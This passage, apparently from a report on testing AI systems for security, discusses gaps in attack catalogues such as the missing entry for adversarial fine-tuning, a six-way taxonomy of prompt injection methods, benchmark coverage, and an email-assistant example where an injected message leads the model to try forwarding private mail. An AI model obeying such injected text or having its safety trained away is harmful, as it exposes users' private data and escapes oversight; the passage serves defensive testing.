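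The categories also don't specify which attacks to use. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, note that OWASP doesn't aim to catalogue attackers' methods in detail. They describe eleven types of attack and look for each in MITRE ATLAS, which sorts attacks by attackers' goals and techniques, and in a NIST taxonomy, which sorts them by type of system and objective. They found no entry in either for adversarial fine-tuning, the deliberate removal of a model's safety by further training. A tester who uses only the attacks listed in either catalogue could miss the one that made the repair necessary.

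Damianakis and Psounis divide injections more finely, by six ways of influencing a model, such as making text appear to come from a trusted source, hiding its meaning from inspection or giving the model a reason to comply. Widely used agent benchmarks cover only part of this range, and attackers in one adaptive competition favoured methods that the benchmarks underrepresent. A good score on one benchmark is therefore a poor basis for claiming to have covered the whole prompt injection category.

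OWASP advises assuming that a prompt injection attack will eventually get past the model, and limiting what the model can then do. For the email assistant, a model test would measure how often a stranger's message makes it try to forward private mail, while an application test would measure how often the mail is actually sent. If the software asks the employee to approve every new recipient, the rate of mail sent could be close to zero even when the model often tries to forward it. That protection would disappear if someone moved the repaired model to an application without the approval step.
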